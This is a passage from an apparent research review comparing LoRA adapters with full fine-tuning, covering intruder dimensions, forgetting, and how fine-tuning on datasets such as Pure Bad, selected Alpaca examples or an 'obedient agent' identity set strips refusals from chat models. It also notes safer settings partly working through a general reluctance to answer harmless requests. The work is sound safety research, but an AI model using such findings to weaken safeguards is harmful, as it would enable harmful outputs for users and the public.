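Setting λ to 0 removes the intruder, while setting it to 1 leaves the model unchanged. The table gives results for Llama 2, and both columns show the percentage change from the unmodified fine-tuned model. Forgetting here means the increase in loss on text like the pretraining data.

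| Training data and rank | λ | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, rank 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Math, rank 16 | 0.7 | −2.7% | −28.2% |
| Math, rank 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Math, rank 256 | 0.7 | +0.5% | −15.5% |
| Code, rank 16 | 0.3 | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Code, rank 16 | 0.7 | −0.1% | −13.2% |
| Code, rank 256 | 0.3 | −4.3% | −12.8% |
| Code, rank 256 | 0.7 | −0.9% | −7.0% |

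In the best case, scaling the intruders to 0.3 of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and reduced accuracy by only 0.1%. The same change to the rank-16 math adapter reduced its accuracy by 15%, so the intruders sometimes contribute to task performance. Milder scaling reduced accuracy less. For a rank-8 RoBERTa adapter trained to detect duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 removed 33.2% of the forgetting with no loss of accuracy.

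Making the intruders stronger increased forgetting while barely affecting task accuracy. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank an original direction with a singular value similar to an intruder's, and forgetting increased, so shrinking just any strong direction does not reduce forgetting. But shrinking an intruder also undoes part of the update, and undoing any part of it might reduce forgetting. A stricter control would shrink some other part of the same update by an equal amount.

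Cadenhead and colleagues found that intruder counts often did not match generalization error, the gap between a model's loss on new examples of the fine-tuning task and its loss on the training examples. For instance, with full fine-tuning on one language task, RoBERTa had some of the fewest intruders but the worst generalization error. This mismatch is a reason not to use intruder counts as a general measure of model quality, but it isn't evidence against a link with forgetting, which concerns abilities outside the fine-tuning task.

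### Training on several tasks in a row

If each adapter adds its own intruders, the intruders should accumulate as adapters are merged one after another into the same model. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence: MNLI, duplicate questions, movie-review sentiment, two tests of common sense, and fact verification. After each task, they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. They then tested the model on all six tasks, retraining only the small output layer that each task requires.

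Adapters and full fine-tuning did equally well on MNLI at first. As training continued, performance on earlier tasks declined much faster with adapters of every rank than with full fine-tuning, and it declined fastest at low ranks. Training on each task added new intruder dimensions to the adapter-trained models, while full fine-tuning largely preserved the original directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging them all.

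Cadenhead and colleagues observed a similar accumulation within a single task. They tested methods that periodically merge the adapter and start a new one on the same data. In all three experiments, these methods produced more intruders than the corresponding single-adapter methods.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports less forgetting with LoRA than with full fine-tuning in sequential training, although full fine-tuning finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. In a six-task extension, LoRA's average forgetting stayed near zero for the early tasks, then jumped when training reached a particular new task, with most of the loss on one earlier task. The experiments used a single LoRA configuration, so differences in rank, learning rate or tasks could explain why this result disagrees with those that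 favor full fine-tuning.

### How strong an update must be

Xie and Alanwar derived a formula for the strength at which an adapter starts to produce an intruder. Suppose we multiply a trained adapter's contribution by an adjustable factor s, so that the weight matrix becomes

W + sγBA

Here γ is LoRA's usual multiplier, such as α/r, and s = 1 gives the adapter as trained. If σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, the strongest direction in the update has strength sγσ₁(BA). The intruder threshold s* is the value of s at which an intruder first appears. For a square matrix, the derivation has five steps:

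1. Reduce the update to its strongest direction, t·uvᵀ, with strength t, input direction v and output direction u.
2. Assume that u and v point in random directions relative to the original matrix. Each then overlaps slightly, and about equally, with all the original singular vectors. The result depends only on the original singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ, and not on their directions.
3. Under this assumption, the updated matrix has a new singular value z, larger than all the original ones, if 1/t = φ(z). The function φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over all the original singular values.
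4. φ(z) decreases as z increases, so its highest value is at the lowest point allowed, z₀, just above σ₁. If t is less than 1/φ(z₀), then 1/t is too large for φ to reach, and no new dominant direction appears. The critical strength is therefore θ = 1/φ(z₀).
5. Setting the adapter's strength sγσ₁(BA) equal to θ gives

s* = θ / (γσ₁(BA))

The adapter as trained produces an intruder if s* is below 1, but is too weak to produce one if s* is above 1. Rectangular matrices add a term to the formula but don't change the reasoning.

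The critical strength depends on how many strong directions the original matrix has. Suppose its largest singular value, σ₁, is 1, and take z₀ = 1.01. If nearly all the other singular values are close to 0, φ(z₀) is about 0.99, and a new direction needs a strength of about 1.01 to become dominant. If half of them are close to 0.8 instead, φ(z₀) rises to about 1.82 and the critical strength falls to 0.55. By this formula, a random direction can become an intruder at a strength below σ₁, the threshold that Shuttleworth and colleagues had suggested.

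The choice of z₀ introduces some uncertainty. If z₀ equals σ₁, one term of φ becomes infinite and the critical strength falls to zero, so z₀ has to be slightly higher than σ₁. Xie and Alanwar varied z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁, which changed θ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in a typical matrix of the main language models they studied.

### How well the formula predicts intruders

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven base models. They scanned each adapted weight matrix at 25 values of s and took the threshold to be the lowest value at which an intruder appeared among the top ten directions, using a cutoff of 0.5. Across 9,840 scans, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of matrices.

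The 82% figure is little evidence that the formula can tell one matrix from another, because the thresholds of matrices within one adapter tend to be similar. Guessing the adapter's median measured threshold for every matrix came within a factor of two 83% of the time. That guess isn't a usable alternative to the formula, since it requires the scans that the formula is meant to replace.

Better evidence of that comes from the rank correlation between predicted and measured thresholds, which averaged 0.66 within each adapter. Given one matrix with an intruder at the trained strength and one without, the formula would identify the one with the intruder about 89% of the time. However, simply using σ₁ as the critical strength gave a slightly higher rank correlation of 0.72, but it was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for only 71% of matrices.

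The formula did worst on matrices with a few singular values far above the rest. Xie and Alanwar therefore made a second estimate that ignored those outliers, and took the geometric mean of the two estimates. The combined estimate was within a factor of two for 98% of matrices. They chose this combination after seeing the results for their own adapters, but it was also within a factor of two for 99.7% of matrices in six adapters that other people had trained.

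Real intruders usually appeared at a lower strength than the original formula predicted, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Xie and Alanwar traced most of the difference to two simplifications in the formula. It doesn't account for trained updates pointing in non-random directions, or for an adapter having several strong directions, any of which may cross the threshold first.

They then increased the strength of 16 adapters and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For one Llama-3.1-8B math adapter with a median threshold of 1.74, perplexity was 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times. Across the 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity reached 1.5 times the original model's had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median threshold.

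Forgetting therefore begins near the strength at which intruders appear. But an adapter with a large σ₁(BA) has a low threshold by definition, and its update is probably large overall, so scaling it up would do damage at a lower strength even if intruders had no effect. A test has to hold the size of the update constant to separate the effect of intruders from the effect of size.

### Updates of equal size

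Xie and Alanwar tested a rank-256 adapter for Mistral. They divided the weight matrices into those predicted to exceed their thresholds at twice the trained strength and those predicted to stay below. They then applied the update to one group at a time, keeping its total Frobenius norm the same. WikiText-2 perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they updated the matrices predicted to exceed their thresholds, compared with 39 when they updated the others.

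The ratio of 240 exaggerates the difference, because perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss. The loss itself rose by about 7.6 and 2.1, a ratio of 3.6. The effects were smaller in other models. In Qwen2.5-7B at four times the trained strength, perplexity rose by 4.20 in one case and 2.69 in the other, a ratio of about 1.6. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was about 1.5.

These ratios may understate the effect, since matching the norms pushed some matrices in the weaker group past their own thresholds. The test shows that the location of an update matters at a given size, and that the formula identifies the more vulnerable locations. But the two groups are different parts of the model, and the matrices above their thresholds may be more sensitive for unrelated reasons, so the test doesn't prove that the intruders cause all of the additional damage.

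In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar added artificial updates of equal Frobenius norm to about 24 of Qwen's weight matrices and looked for intruders, but did not measure forgetting.

| Artificial update | Result |
|---|---|
| One direction, unrelated to the original ones | Intruders in every matrix, at the predicted strength |
| Sixteen directions, unrelated to the original ones | Intruders at about three times that strength |
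| One direction, aligned with the strongest original ones | No intruders at any strength |
| Many directions, aligned with the strongest original ones | No intruders at any strength |
| One direction, aligned with weaker original ones | A new dominant singular value, but no intruder |

An update thus has to be strong, concentrated and unlike the original directions to produce an intruder.

This helps to explain why full fine-tuning rarely produces intruders. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on the same data, the updates were spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. In a typical matrix, the strongest new direction had only 0.005 times the critical strength needed to produce an intruder in Qwen, and 0.008 times in Llama. All 420 matrices were below their thresholds.

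Xie and Alanwar attribute the gap to this spreading, but spreading alone probably doesn't explain all of it. At equal Frobenius norm, spreading an update evenly over 385 directions makes its strongest direction only about 20 times weaker than in a rank-1 update, and 5 times weaker than in an evenly spread rank-16 update. The remaining difference suggests that the full fine-tuning updates were also smaller overall, unless much of their strength lay along the strongest original directions, which this measurement excludes. Smaller updates would be expected, since full fine-tuning usually uses lower learning rates. Weaker updates can help with adapters too. On Mistral, capping alpha or halving the learning rate reduced forgetting.

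### Alignment with directions the model already uses

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied the value matrices of Qwen 3 0.6B, which determine what information the attention layers pass on from each token. For each matrix, they measured how much of the dominant input direction, the one the original matrix amplifies most, lay within the set of input directions that the adapter responds to. They divided the result by the amount expected for a random adapter of the same rank, so a score above 1 means more alignment than chance.

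Scores were consistently above 1. With ranks 8 and 32, they rose during training, as if the adapters were increasingly aligning with the model's dominant direction. Koubbi and colleagues argue that this interference with existing features leads to forgetting, which they measured as worse next-token prediction on a dataset unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They did not test the claim by removing the aligned part of an adapter. Their supporting theory describes a simplified transformer, and they report that very few attention layers in Llama 2 satisfy its assumptions.

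Adapters can align with a dominant original direction and still create intruders, partly because Koubbi and colleagues' score is about input directions, while the intruder test compares output directions. An adapter can respond to an input feature that the model already uses heavily and add something new to the output. Suppose an update responds only to the dominant input direction, which the original matrix maps to σ₁u₁. If the update adds t·u, where u is unrelated to the original output directions, the output becomes σ₁u₁ + t·u. Once t exceeds about 1.7σ₁, the similarity between this output and u₁ falls below 0.5, and its direction can count as an intruder.

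The other reason is that alignment above chance may still be slight. In a layer with 1,024 inputs, a random rank-8 adapter would capture 8/1,024, or 0.8%, of the squared length of the dominant direction. A score of 5 would mean about 4%. The adapter also has seven other independent directions, which need not align with anything. Only close alignment on both sides would prevent intruders, as in Xie and Alanwar's artificial updates.

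A second experiment by Koubbi and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that concentrated updates are harmful in themselves. They added random matrices of rank 4 to 256 to the model and found that the loss depended on the Frobenius norm but not on the rank. At equal norm, the strongest direction in a rank-4 random matrix is roughly eight times as strong as in a rank-256 one. If a strong new direction were enough to cause forgetting, the rank-4 matrices should have done more damage than the rank-256 ones.

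One possible explanation is that a random direction rarely matches the model's actual inputs, so even a strong one has little effect on most text. A trained adapter responds to features that do occur in text, so inputs activate its strongest directions much more often. This would fit Koubbi and colleagues' finding that rank did affect forgetting when they trained the adapters. The harm an intruder does would then depend on how often ordinary inputs activate it, as well as on its strength.

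All these studies measured forgetting through perplexity, prediction loss or benchmark accuracy. None counted refusals, so they do not show whether intruder dimensions weaken safety behavior.

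## How adapters, full fine-tuning and training settings affect refusals

Experiments that measure refusals usually compare whole training recipes. Few report the size or spectrum of the weight update, so they are better evidence of how much safety behavior a recipe removes than of why it does so.

### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets, separately using an adapter and full fine-tuning. Three datasets are ordinary: dialogue summaries (SamSum), 100 random Alpaca examples and 100 random GSM8K math problems. "Alpaca Top 100" contains 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected, by comparing gradients, to weaken refusals in Llama 2. Two datasets consist of deliberately bad financial and medical advice. The last, Pure Bad, pairs 100 harmful requests with answers that comply.

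Each model then answered 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table lists the average scores.

| Dataset | Llama, full | Llama, adapter | Qwen, full | Qwen, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| SamSum | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
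| GSM8K, random 100 | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Pure Bad | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

Neither adapters nor full fine-tuning is always safer. In Llama, the selected Alpaca examples barely affected the adapter-trained model (1.18) but severely damaged the fully fine-tuned one (3.70). Risky financial advice did more damage to the adapter-trained model (4.71) than to the fully fine-tuned one (3.82).

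On the four datasets without harmful content, full fine-tuning scored worse than the adapter in seven of eight comparisons. On Pure Bad and the two sets of bad advice, the adapter scored worse in five of six. Springer and colleagues class the bad advice as "seemingly benign", along with Alpaca Top 100, but training on it teaches the model to mislead people, so the bad-advice results are weak evidence about benign fine-tuning.

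The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of method. An adapter trained on 100 math problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63 but left Llama's unchanged.

The comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning didn't control for how much each method learned. Both used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁴ for Qwen and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama, but the adapters (rank 64, α = 128) trained for three epochs (passes through the data) and full fine-tuning for only one. At four examples per step, the adapters trained for 75 steps on a dataset of 100 examples, while full fine-tuning trained for 25. Springer and colleagues report neither task performance nor the size of the updates, so readers can't correct for the difference.

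Adapters usually need a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so a shared rate probably undertrained the adapters, overtrained the full models, or both. That could explain why the Llama adapters hardly changed on ordinary data, and why the two methods gave closer results in Qwen, where the learning rate was twice as high. It can't explain the result on financial advice, where the same Llama adapter settings, again with 100 examples, produced a score of 4.71. The adapter lost nearly all its refusals in 75 steps, so neither its form nor a low learning rate alone protects them. Adapters may have done worse on the harmful datasets because of the extra epochs, in which they were trained on each bad example three times.

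The earlier comparisons by Qi and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues also gave opposite results. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and measured the share of AdvBench requests that got an unsafe answer. The share was 3.72% with a LoRA adapter and 15.96% with full fine-tuning at default settings. They attribute the difference to LoRA limiting the norm of the update, but LoRA limits only the update's rank.

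Better training settings alone reduced the unsafe rate of full fine-tuning to 4.62%, so full fine-tuning achieved nearly all of the adapter's apparent advantage.

### Learning rate and batch size

Kim and colleagues started from the settings of Qi and colleagues: a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of eight examples on each of two GPUs. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of gradient accumulation steps (how many batches' gradients the optimizer combines before it changes the weights). When a setting slowed learning, they trained for more epochs. They counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". GPT-4o also rated the answers from 1 to 5, and separately scored each model out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following.

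| Data | Training | Unsafe answers | Mean harmfulness score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default | 15.96% | 1.594 | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Best settings | 4.62% | 1.338 | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 2.70% | 1.024 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Default | 18.46% | 1.634 | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Best settings | 8.08% | 1.340 | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 3.08% | 1.052 | 5.38 |

The often-quoted fall in unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% is between two fine-tuned models, so the 16% is not the original model's rate.

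Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation steps all reduced the unsafe rate at similar MT-Bench scores. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the unsafe rate stayed high over many epochs. With a lower learning rate, training for longer reduced it from 15.56% to 8.56%, with no loss on MT-Bench. The best settings also helped in other model families. After training on Dolly, they cut the unsafe rate from 63.46% to 13.27% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% in Phi-3.

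*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) supports the finding on learning rate. Its experiments used the unusual examples in benign datasets that do the most damage to safety. Harmfulness rose as the learning rate went above 5 × 10⁻⁵ and then leveled off. Batch size had a less regular effect. With 100 selected Dolly examples, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes of 10 to 20 instead of falling steadily as batches grew. The effect of batch size is hard to interpret by itself because, for a fixed number of epochs, larger batches mean both fewer steps and smoother ones.

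Similar MT-Bench scores don't show that Kim and colleagues' safer models learned as much from the fine-tuning data as the less safe ones. MT-Bench measures general conversational ability, which a chat model has before it is trained on Dolly, so a model that learned almost nothing from Dolly could keep both its refusals and its score. The scores are also noisy or inconsistent. Kim and colleagues report both 3.88 and 4.46 for what appears to be the same default Dolly model, a larger gap than most of those between methods.

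One attack dataset has ten examples that train the model to take on the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. Fine-tuning on them with default settings gave an unsafe rate of 45.77%, while the best settings gave 0%. The MT-Bench score was 3.03 in both cases. The simplest explanation for the 0% is that the model never adopted the obedient identity, and MT-Bench doesn't test whether it did.

The improvement was also smaller on tests other than AdvBench, which Kim and colleagues used in their sweeps. In Llama 2 trained on Dolly, the best settings lowered the unsafe rate on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, only from 57.50% to 48.85%. The rate rose slightly on a test of toxic text continuations, from 5.66% to 6.37%. The score on complex but harmless requests fell from 80.48% to 74.76%, so part of the gain in safety may have come from a general reluctance to answer.

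### Does the size of the update explain the loss?

Kim and colleagues argue that a model keeps refusing when its weights stay close to their original values. They found that the unsafe rate was positively correlated with how far the weights moved. This correlation alone is weak evidence, since a higher learning rate changes the path the weights take as well as how far they move.

Their mixing experiment tests the effect of update size more directly. They blended the original weights back into a fine-tuned model, up to an equal mix of the two. The unsafe rate fell as the share of original weights rose, while MT-Bench scores stayed fairly steady. Blending shrinks the update without changing its rank, its directions or the relative strengths of its singular values. So for a given update, size affects refusals, just as scaling a finished adapter up or down affects general forgetting.

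Kim and colleagues also added random noise to all the weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 was enough to remove the model's safety behavior, while its MT-Bench score declined slowly. This noise is spread over every direction and is unrelated to any task, so a large enough change can make refusals fail even if it isn't concentrated. But the noise is large, with a Frobenius norm of about 16 for a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so the test is weak evidence about whether smaller, more structured updates cause damage in the same way.

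A penalty on weight movement helped less than the size explanation would predict. On Dolly, it reduced the unsafe rate only from 15.96% to 14.42% and lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 3.81. On Alpaca, the unsafe rate didn't change. Replaying safety examples during training reduced the unsafe rate on Dolly much further, to 4.81%. A-GEM, a method that uses safety examples to block steps that would increase the loss on them, reduced it to 0.58%, though MT-Bench again fell to 3.81. Kim and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved under each method, so the penalty may have been too weak. But A-GEM's success suggests that the direction of each step matters as well as its length.

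### Averaging the weights during training

Weight averaging gave Kim and colleagues their lowest unsafe rates among methods that need no safety data. At each step, they updated a running average of the weights (an exponential moving average):

θ̄ₜ = ηθ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η)θₜ

Here θₜ is the current set of weights, θ̄ₜ is the average, and η sets how much of the old average to keep. A larger η made the model safer. Raising η from 0.01 to 0.25 lowered the unsafe rate on Dolly from 10.19% to 2.70% and raised the MT-Bench score from 4.00 to 4.33. At 0.4 the unsafe rate reached zero, but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29. Updating the average only every fifth or tenth step left the unsafe rate above 12%.

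On the harder tests, averaging produced fewer unsafe responses than the best ordinary settings and reduced helpfulness less. Its unsafe rate on WildJailbreak was 37.25%, compared with 48.85% for the best ordinary settings. It scored 80.00% on harmless requests, close to the 80.48% for default fine-tuning.

Kim and colleagues attribute this result to the average retaining the original model's safety knowledge, but the published formula doesn't support that explanation. With η = 0.25, three quarters of the average comes from the current weights, and its mean lag behind them is only a third of a step. If each training step started from the average instead, the effect would be the same as cutting the learning rate by a quarter. Neither the short lag nor the lower learning rate seems enough to reduce the unsafe rate from 16% to 2.7%. A pull toward the original weights at every step would fit the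 results better, but the formula doesn't contain one. The paper also gives η as 0.1 in its description of the method and 0.25 in the comparison of settings, so it's worth checking the code before using the method.

### Training for more epochs

Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers so that they could follow learning and safety in the same models. They trained adapters for Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on five datasets. These were Alpaca, GSM8K, multiple-choice school science (ARC), longer science questions with reasoning (Science10k) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). All but Alpaca have a standard measure of accuracy. For each model and dataset, they used four adapter configurations, combining rank 16 or 64 with either two types of attention matrix or all the linear layers. They trained for five epochs and tested after each.

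The safety test had 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmarks. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier made by Meta, labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of answers labeled unsafe for the original model and for the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest task accuracy.

| Model | Original | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.39 | 11.23 | 10.76 | 10.65 | 17.14 |
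| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.11 | 6.93 | 3.62 | 6.51 | 7.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.01 | 8.46 | 14.15 | 48.74 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.80 | 7.03 | 5.71 | 35.76 | 7.10 |

Task accuracy improved in all 16 cases, often by a lot. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 45.94% to 68.46% on GSM8K. Harm rose in 11 cases and fell in five. Apart from the two Qwen models trained on ARC, only one increase was larger than three percentage points. A few of the increases are too small to distinguish from chance, since a 7% rate measured on 1,840 questions has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A capable model trained on a narrow task may therefore lose little safety if the developer keeps the most accurate checkpoint. Fine-tuning can even reduce measured harm in a model that starts with weak safety behavior, such as Qwen3-4B.

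More surprisingly, harm generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell, while accuracy continued to improve. By the last epoch, the two 8B models were about as safe as before training, and only Llama-3.2-1B was less safe on average. Under Kalajdzievski's law for general forgetting, more learning comes with more drift, but refusals didn't follow that kind of rule here. Stopping early would have kept a checkpoint that was both less accurate and less safe than the final one.

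Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovered. The learning rate decreased during training, so the later updates were smaller, and this may have helped. That would fit Kim and colleagues' result that longer training helps at low learning rates, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test it.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, saw no recovery. They trained adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca for five epochs, and the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled either kept rising or stayed at its new, higher level. Their learning rate was ten times lower than Vishnubhotla and colleagues', so a low rate doesn't guarantee a recovery. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the versions with only pretraining. If the experiments used those versions,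 the models had little trained-in refusal to lose or recover.

The two studies also defined harm differently. Fraser and colleagues counted answers that complied with the request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted answers that Llama Guard considered unsafe. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-3.2-1B, the results often moved in opposite directions, with unsafe answers becoming rarer from the first epoch to the fifth while compliance increased. The difference in measures may therefore explain some of the disagreement about longer training.

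### Problems with judges and benchmarks

The very high scores of the Qwen models trained on ARC are largely a measurement error. Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and many of the models overfitted so badly that they answered the safety questions with single letters too. Llama Guard labeled many of these answers unsafe. It also labeled a BoolQ-trained model's reply unsafe when the model answered only "FALSE" to a user who claimed to have killed a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence. That reply doesn't help anyone commit a crime. The model has lost the ability to hold a conversation, and the classifier wrongly counts this as a loss of safety.

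Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure the perplexity of the answers, reasoning that incoherent text is hard to predict. The average rate of harm, as measured with Llama Guard, rose with perplexity. They recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. For models trained to give one-letter answers, they suggest making the safety questions multiple-choice, which would better reflect how people will use the model.

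This error could affect comparisons of rank or learning rate. Stronger updates are more likely to make a model incoherent, so a judge that labels incoherent answers as harmful will exaggerate the effect of strong updates on safety and count general forgetting as safety forgetting.

Different tests are open to the error in different degrees:

| Study | Harmful requests | What counts against the model |
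|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | 520 | A high average rating from Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Kim and colleagues, main measure | 520 | No phrase from a list of refusal phrases |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues, main measure | 1,840 | An "unsafe" label from Llama Guard 3 |
| Fraser and colleagues | 440 | Compliance, as judged by a fine-tuned Mistral model |

A list of phrases is the crudest of these measures. An answer of "B" contains no refusal phrase, so it counts as unsafe. An answer that gives full instructions but mentions that the act is illegal counts as safe, because "illegal" is on Kim and colleagues' list. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on samples of ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations, and measured unsafe rates of 0% and 0.19%. Kalajdzievski's adapter, trained on the related OpenOrca data, had halved the model's refusals in a small hand-read test. The phrase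 list may help explain this difference, but the training methods and samples also differed.

Even with better judges, researchers have to choose between counting refusals and counting harmful answers. For models trained on Alpaca, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that compliance was generally more common than harm, because the models answered many requests safely. The two measures agreed more closely in larger models. Fraser and colleagues found a similar gap when they scored answers to hate-speech prompts for toxicity. When asked for insults to use against a relative, their Llama model wrote a vague remark about the economy, while their Mistral model produced real abuse. The judge still recorded the Llama answer as compliance, so counting compliance treats the two answers as equally bad.

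The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion even when the judge stays the same. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was much safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests with clearly harmful intent from the BeaverTails collection. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that results for two safety-preserving adapter methods, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, aren't directly comparable because the papers that introduced them used different layers, ranks, learning rates, safety questions and judges.

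### Chance, and the effect of the data

Most of these experiments report one training run per setting. Fraser and colleagues repeated each of theirs with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. When they retested a single fine-tuned model with some randomness in its answers, the results also varied, and by more than the original model's did. The same model first criticized the user for one hateful request and then, on another attempt, wrote the abuse.

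Variation of this size makes several gaps in Springer and colleagues' table hard to interpret. The nine-point range doesn't translate directly, because they used a different scale and different models. But they give only one score for each combination, and the two methods differ by 0.06 on Qwen with medical advice and by 0.08 with SamSum. Gaps this small could easily reverse with another seed. The gap of 2.52 on Llama with the selected Alpaca examples is much less likely to be due to chance.

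Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the loss comes from fine-tuning itself or from the content of the data. They had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same procedure. Compliance with harmful requests rose far less than with the original answers. With the Dolly questions, compliance was lower than the starting model's after one epoch and slightly higher by the end. Low rank, reduced numerical precision and five epochs of training are therefore not enough by themselves to cause most of the damage.

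They conclude that the content or format of the data is the main cause. That is reasonable, but they didn't measure the weight updates, which probably also differed. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them produces small gradients and probably a smaller or less consistent update. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of the data's content or format from the effect of how far training moves the weights.

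Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned a commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, on Dolly or Alpaca through OpenAI's service. Unlike the GPT-3.5 Turbo models of 2023, it complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning than before. They infer that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service. Since users can't see those safeguards, the result isn't evidence about adapters, but it does show that fine-tuning by a customer doesn't always weaken a model's refusals.

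### Rank, layers and intruder dimensions

None of these studies isolates the effect of rank on refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues came closest to having the necessary data, since they measured accuracy and harm after every epoch for adapters of rank 16 and 64. But their graphs average over both ranks and both choices of layers, and their comparison of accuracy with harm uses whichever configuration was most accurate. Readers can see that the configurations varied, but not which was safer.

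Separating the two ranks would still leave the strength of the update as a confound. Vishnubhotla and colleagues set α equal to the rank, so the multiplier was 1 in every run, and they always used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the rank-64 adapters then changed each layer's output about four times as much per step as the rank-16 adapters. The choice of layers also affects the overall update, because adapting all the linear layers changes many more matrices than adapting two types of attention matrix. If the higher rank or the wider choice of layers proved less safe, a stronger overall update could be the reason.

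A fair test would tune the learning rate for each rank, compare refusals at equal task accuracy, use several seeds and check that the answers are coherent. Kim and colleagues' sweeps do part of this for learning rate, but their weakness is that they use MT-Bench scores in place of accuracy on the fine-tuning task. None of the work described here does even part of this for rank.

The link between intruder dimensions and refusals is also untested, though Springer and colleagues suggest one. Their score for how far an update overlaps with directions that matter for safety tracked harmfulness in full fine-tuning but not clearly in adapters. They suspect that intruder dimensions disturb the score in adapters, but they didn't count any. A first step would be to count both intruder dimensions and refusals in the same adapters. A stronger test would be to repeat Shuttleworth and colleagues' intervention,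 shrinking the intruder dimensions after training, and see whether the model starts refusing harmful requests again.

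## Whether safety has its own directions in weight space

If safety behavior depends on a small, separable part of a model's weights, a developer could find that part and keep the adapter's update out of it, so that the model learns a new task without losing the behavior. For this to work, the weights that refusals depend on must do little else. If the new task depends on them too, an adapter that avoids them may preserve refusals but fail to learn the task.

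### The search for a safety region

The best-known support for the idea is *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), in which Wei, Huang and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the individual weights in Llama 2 chat models, or about 2.5% of the directions in a weight matrix, matter disproportionately for refusals. Damaging these parts weakened refusals far more than general ability. The estimates exclude weights that general ability also needs, including some of the weights that mattered most for safety. Damaging these shared weights made the model worse at everything.

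Wei and colleagues also tested freezing the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning as a defense. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama 2 failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests with nothing frozen, and 89% with about two thirds of its weights frozen. Freezing helped more after training on only ten examples, cutting the rate from 53% to 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. A refusal depends on the whole network, so changes to other weights can alter the frozen weights' inputs or outweigh their outputs. An adapter can therefore weaken refusals without changing the safety-critical weights.

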